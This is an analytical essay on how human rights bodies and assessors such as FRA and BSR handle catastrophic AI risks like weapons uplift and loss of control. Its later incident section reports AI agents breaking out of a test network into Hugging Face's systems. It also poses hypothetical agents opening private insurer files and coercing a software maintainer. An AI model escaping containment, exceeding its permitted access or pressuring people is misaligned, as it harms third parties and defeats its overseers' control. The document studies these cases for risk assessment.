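A critic can read this record as evidence that human rights bodies overlooked catastrophic risks. B-Tech's list of the most significant harms had no heading for weapons, the working group left out developers, and as late as June 2026 OHCHR located the high risks in policing, borders, welfare and the military. Türk raised existential risk only after a company's agents had broken into another company's systems, and he attributed the concern to the industry. Human rights bodies provide little early warning if they have to learn about a danger from the firms that create it.

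A defender of the UN bodies would answer that they had already covered the danger under the right to life. The Human Rights Committee had warned about nuclear weapons in 1984 and about foreseeable threats from private actors in General Comment 36, and it did not need to repeat this for each new technology. The defender would add that the experts have mandates, and that a rapporteur on free expression who wrote about virology would be working outside their mandate and expertise. No one had died of an AI-assisted epidemic, while AI was already causing discrimination, so it was reasonable to pay attention to discrimination.

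The point about mandates is convincing for Khan and Bailliet, but it does not excuse the High Commissioner's office, whose task covers all human rights, including the right to life. Türk needed no new powers to say what he said in September, so he could have said it in February. More likely, he and his staff had other priorities and changed them when the evidence changed. In fairness, the office has little money for technical work of its own. Türk told the Council in the same speech that chronic underfunding was endangering the treaty committees, and nothing suggests that any UN human rights body could run a capability test.

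The defence based on the right to life is legally sound but gives an assessor little to act on. A committee can briefly state a duty to prevent foreseeable threats, but someone still has to explain what that duty requires of a company about to release a model. B-Tech's taxonomy was the obvious place to do this. It could easily have listed weapons uplift as an example under physical harm and noted that only a test can establish it.

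In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (November 2025), Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment 36, writes that people had strong expectations of human rights bodies on AI and that these "remain largely unmet". In his view, most international documents are either general principles or detailed technical rules that don't use the language of human rights. He sees little in between, which is the level at which an assessor works.

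Shany also criticises the way human rights bodies enforce rights, one victim at a time. The harm AI does is often dispersed and hidden, which he thinks makes this process "largely ineffective". The complaints about nuclear weapons failed for a similar reason. Shany bases his criticism on ordinary harms such as opaque profiling, so the problem is not limited to catastrophes, although it is worst there.

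Part of his argument also weakens the defenders' position. He warns against relying too much on courts and expert committees to stretch old treaties to cover new technology, and against overloading rights that governments created for other purposes. Arguing that the right to life already covers engineered epidemics and runaway agents stretches that right somewhat, though less for epidemics. Many human rights lawyers worry equally about the alternative of inventing new rights, which may devalue existing ones.

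Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles, which he would develop first as non-binding guidance. His paper concentrates on access to AI, data protection, bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability. He uses "catastrophic" for mistakes such as operating on the wrong organ or giving away someone's entire savings, which harm one identifiable person.

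Such a list could also include a principle requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check the results. Türk has similarly called for independent verification. But if only a victim could invoke the principle, it would fail for the reason Shany gives, so its drafters would have to let a regulator or an association invoke it before anyone was hurt.

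## What completed assessments and the incidents of 2026 show

UN bodies and designers of assessment methods describe what assessors should look for, but assessors may record something quite different. If they never mention an engineered epidemic, the three units may be the reason, or the assessors may be doing the job badly.

### Ordinary practice in Europe

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) advises EU institutions and governments. Its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, focusing on AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The study covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, so the welfare case would have suited it well. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public, whom FRA does not treat as representative.

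None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In some cases, people interviewed about the same system disagreed over whether it was high-risk.

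The interviews ran from summer 2024 to early 2025, before the AI Act's assessment duties applied, and many interviewees were still waiting for guidance. There were also only 38 interviews, so even if all of them had been with randomly chosen providers or deployers, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 8 per cent (3/38).

Still, the finding makes it harder to blame the units when an assessment omits catastrophic risks. A company that sells software to schools without considering the right to education would probably overlook the risk of an epidemic under any method. FRA did not study developers of general-purpose models or ask about weapons or loss of control, so its study shows only that many assessors were not yet using the units properly, even where they fit best.

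Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA warns that it cannot be the only one, partly because people tend to trust a system's output too much.

When the study came out, FRA was helping the AI Office write the template for Article 27. The study recommends that guidance for the template focus on privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to remedies, and that accompanying material explain other rights for each high-risk area. The right to life would then be among those other rights, which is reasonable for recruitment software but would not encourage an assessor to consider mass death.

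FRA also wants governments to fund more testing of AI systems, especially for bias. Tests for bias and for weapons uplift both measure what a system does before it harms anyone, so rights specialists have no reason in principle to leave capability testing to others.

### An experienced assessor

Weak practice is a poor explanation when the assessor knows the method well, and the consultancy BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments. In February 2025, it published *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, which covers a whole industry rather than one product. The value chain runs from the suppliers of training data to the developers of general-purpose models, the companies that build products on those models, the organisations that deploy the products, and the users.

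BSR took its list of rights from nine UN human rights instruments and the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. Its evidence came from published research, its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products, and interviews with researchers, civil society organisations and people from every part of the value chain. It consulted academics and civil society organisations about the significance of the value chain to establish how each participant is connected to a harm and who has to remedy it. BSR recognised that billions of people could be affected, which is the same problem of scale that critics raise about catastrophes, and it still completed the assessment.

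BSR has an interest in the industry it assessed. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it thanks staff at OpenAI and Google for their input. But it also criticises developers, for example for competing so fast that they may neglect safety.

The assessment describes 18 risks in six categories.

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | Stereotypes and incitement to discrimination; misrepresentation of groups; discrimination in decisions; poor performance for some groups |
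| Access to information | False outputs; disinformation; floods of synthetic content |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data; invasive analysis; sexual images made without consent |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Job losses; use of creators' work without permission; cyberattacks |
| Bodily integrity | Incitement of violence; help with violence or harassment; failures of critical systems |
| Freedom of thought and opinion | Weaker critical thinking; personalised manipulation |

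BSR did not rank these categories. It considered severity only in general terms, because the seriousness of a harm and the chance of putting it right vary so much between uses. It left out its usual analysis of likelihood, which it considered less informative for a whole industry than for one product. But it said that bad actors were certain to try to exploit generative AI, and that assessors had to anticipate harms that had not yet appeared.

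### Where the hazards disappear

The assessment mentions catastrophic hazards early, in its overview of the technology. BSR lists "weapons acquisition" and "self-proliferation" among the dangerous capabilities that models might develop, along with models that could gain power and resources or act without human control. These descriptions are fairly close to weapons uplift and loss of control.

Neither hazard is among the 18 risks. Weapons appear in the risk tables only as something a failing critical system might discharge by accident. The example closest to the agent case is an AI interface that misinterprets an instruction and cuts off the electricity. It could hurt the same people as the agent, but it belongs to the electricity supplier and is not trying to stay in anyone's computers.

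A low score for likelihood cannot explain the omission, since BSR set likelihood aside. Ignorance cannot explain it either, because the assessors had already named the capabilities. The format of the tables is not the obstacle, at least for weapons uplift. Each table shows how different companies and users could contribute to a harm, and the pathogen case fits easily:

- A data supplier includes detailed laboratory instructions in a training set.
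- The model's developer releases it without testing whether it helps beginners make a weapon.
- A second company builds a biology tutor on the model and adds no safeguards of its own.
- A user deliberately misuses the tutor to make a pathogen.

The right to life is already listed under bodily integrity, and people without access to hospitals could go in the section on vulnerable groups. The user's crime would not disqualify the example, because the entry on disinformation already describes criminals or foreign interests using fake recordings to mislead voters during an election. Nobody could list those voters beforehand. BSR also says generative AI lowers the barriers to producing synthetic content, which is an uplift argument applied to propaganda.

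The most likely explanation is how the assessors chose the risks. BSR says the six categories come from its experience assessing generative AI products and related business operations. Drawing on experience is a good way to find recurring harms, but it favours harms that people have already seen. An engineered epidemic could not have come up in a client's complaints or in a study of past victims. The assessors may also have thought that AI safety specialists were already dealing with that risk, though they do not say so.

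The date also matters, because in early 2025 there was less evidence that models could help with weapons than Anthropic had by 2026. BSR calls its list illustrative and expects it to change with the technology, so an updated edition could add both hazards without changing the method. Adding loss of control would take more work, because the tables generally trace a harm through somebody's product or decision to use it, and an agent might cause harm before it is part of any product.

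BSR's recommendations have a similar gap. The seven addressed to developers of general-purpose models cover subjects including training data, working conditions and documentation, but none directs a developer to test for dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere BSR calls for continuous safety evaluations, and it criticises many existing evaluations for measuring capabilities instead of effects on people. That criticism is fair when a test ignores who gets hurt, but a developer has to measure a capability to find out whether a model makes it easier to build weapons.

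BSR warns that a developer cannot take back a model once anybody can download and modify it, and suggests releasing models in phases or screening the companies that want access. Following this advice would help a great deal in the pathogen case, but a developer would need a test to decide which models require such caution.

The assessors also doubt that developers can deal with every risk in the underlying model, because an output that is harmful in one setting may be harmless in another. For instance, a threat to kill someone is acceptable in a novel but not from a children's tutor. This argument works less well for weapons. A virologist may have a legitimate use for dangerous information, but detailed help with releasing a pathogen has few good uses in any setting, and a small company building a homework app is unlikely to have anyone who can test whether the model provides it.

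### Tolerance and responsibility

BSR's companion guide, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), describes what a developer would have to do once someone had listed the hazard. BSR rejects "risk tolerance", the idea that a company can accept some risk and do little or nothing about it. It also keeps the Guiding Principles' rule against offsetting, so the developer in the pathogen case could not excuse a small risk of an epidemic by pointing to the medicines its model might help discover.

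This is stricter in principle than a capability threshold, which allows a developer to release a model once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The difference may be smaller in practice, because BSR accepts that no company can remove every risk and that some rights conflict. A developer that follows the guide may therefore still release a model with some risk left. It would have to keep trying to reduce that risk, but the guide doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer should cancel the release.

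BSR handles conflicts between rights through counterbalancing, which is based on the reasoning of human rights courts. A developer that wants to block questions about virology, for example, has to show that the block serves a legitimate aim, does not discriminate, and is the least restrictive measure that would work. It should also look for another way to preserve the purpose of the restricted right, perhaps by giving approved researchers access. The developer can hardly show that the block is necessary without knowing how much dangerous help the model gives, so even counterbalancing depends on a capability test.

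A company's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm. A company causes a harm if its own actions are enough to bring it about, and contributes if it enables or encourages someone else to cause it. In both cases it owes remedy. A company that is only linked to a harm through its product should use its influence to reduce the harm, but does not have to provide remedy. In BSR's example, a developer is only linked to the harm when bad actors trick its well-protected chatbot into helping with a disinformation campaign.

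By the same reasoning, the developer in the pathogen case might owe the survivors nothing if its safeguards were good. If it knew or should have known about the danger and did nothing, BSR would be more likely to say it contributed to the harm. The "should have known" standard prevents a developer from improving its position by refusing to test. Canada's questionnaire lacks that protection because it gives unknown answers the lowest score.

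### Assessments that companies keep private

Outsiders can examine few human rights assessments of particular AI products. BSR says that companies and assessors had published few in full before its own appeared, and it cites Microsoft's assessment of cloud computing and AI for businesses as an example of a published one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished assessments behind BSR's study contain a discussion of weapons that does not appear in the public version.

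This also makes it difficult to compare rights assessment with hazard-first assessment. BSR studied a whole industry and FRA interviewed people about many systems, so neither study is directly comparable to Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. A fair comparison would give the same model to two teams with the same budget. One team would start from rights and the other from dangerous capabilities, and neither would see the other's work. The results would show which hazards each team found and which tests it requested. Including a model with a known dangerous capability would also test whether the rights team finds it without a hint.

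### The units after an incident

Incidents are another way to test the units, because an assessor can compare what happened with what she could have written beforehand. The table applies the units to the Hugging Face break-in and to two hypothetical incidents involving different kinds of victim.

| Incident | Directly affected | Rights | Group an assessor could have named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
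| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A company, and any users whose information the agents reached | Possibly privacy and property | Organisations whose computers the agents could reach |
| An agent opens private files on a public health insurer's website | Patients, if the files concern them | Privacy | People whose information is on public websites with weak security |
| An agent pressures someone who maintains widely used software | The maintainer, then perhaps the software's users | Perhaps privacy or freedom of opinion; perhaps none | Maintainers of widely used software |

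The most obvious victim of the Hugging Face break-in was the company itself. European human rights law protects companies' property, but BSR reserves the term "rightsholder" for individuals. An assessor using that definition would have to look for affected individuals, such as users with private work on the platform. If the agents had not reached anyone's information, she might record hardly any human rights impact, even though the break-in worried the whole industry.

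Before the test, the assessor could not have singled out Hugging Face or its users unless she had a reason to think the agents would go there. She could have written "organisations whose computers the agents could reach", but only if she had first considered that the agents might get out of the test network. She needed to identify how harm could occur before she could usefully describe the group it might affect.

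Responsibility is clearer than in the pathogen case because no outside criminal was involved. OpenAI built and ran the agents, so it would probably count as having caused any harm to users. BSR had thought that developers of general-purpose models were less likely than deployers and users to cause harm on their own. It had treated model evaluation mainly as a safeguard, with the risk that incomplete tests might give people false confidence. It had not considered that the test itself might injure somebody outside the company.

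In the health insurer example, affected persons and rights harms would work well as units after the incident. If the files contained the records of 40,000 patients, the insurer could tell them what the agent had opened, offer help and find out whether anyone had copied the records. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the patients' privacy even if nobody uses the information against them. But if the files were only technical manuals, the agent would have behaved the same way without affecting any patient's privacy.

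Beforehand, an assessor could have listed patients as one of many groups with sensitive information online. She could also have asked a patients' organisation how quickly people would want a warning and which records would be most damaging to expose. Those answers would have helped her plan for a breach, but the patients could not have told her whether the agent was likely to ignore its limits.

The software maintainer is the easiest victim to consult. Many programs depend on small pieces of software that one person looks after, sometimes unpaid. Suppose an AI agent sends such a person increasingly aggressive messages to get a code change accepted. Maintainers could tell the agent's developer in advance what kinds of pressure they already face and which checks would help them refuse. The developer's testers might not know this.

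The rights at stake are less clear. A threat to publish private information would raise a privacy issue, and serious coercion might affect freedom of opinion, but a few rude messages might infringe no right. An assessor who looked only at the messages would miss the larger danger that, if the maintainer gave in and the change was malicious, it could reach everyone who installed the software.

One real incident and two hypothetical ones cannot show how often affected persons and rights harms would fail as units of assessment, and all three are far less serious than a catastrophe. In each, the victims survive and somebody can investigate, so an assessor can later identify the victims who were missing from the assessment. That would be impossible after extinction and perhaps after a lasting loss of control.

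Small incidents can also be important as near misses. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions between planes because the same mistake could kill hundreds of people next time. The usual severity criteria would rank a break-in with few victims and repairable damage below daily discrimination against thousands of people. That ranking is right for deciding who needs help first, but OpenAI also had good reason to delay parts of Astra's development after the Hugging Face break-in. A rights assessor could account for such warnings by asking after every incident what the same behaviour could do if the agent had more access and nobody could stop it.
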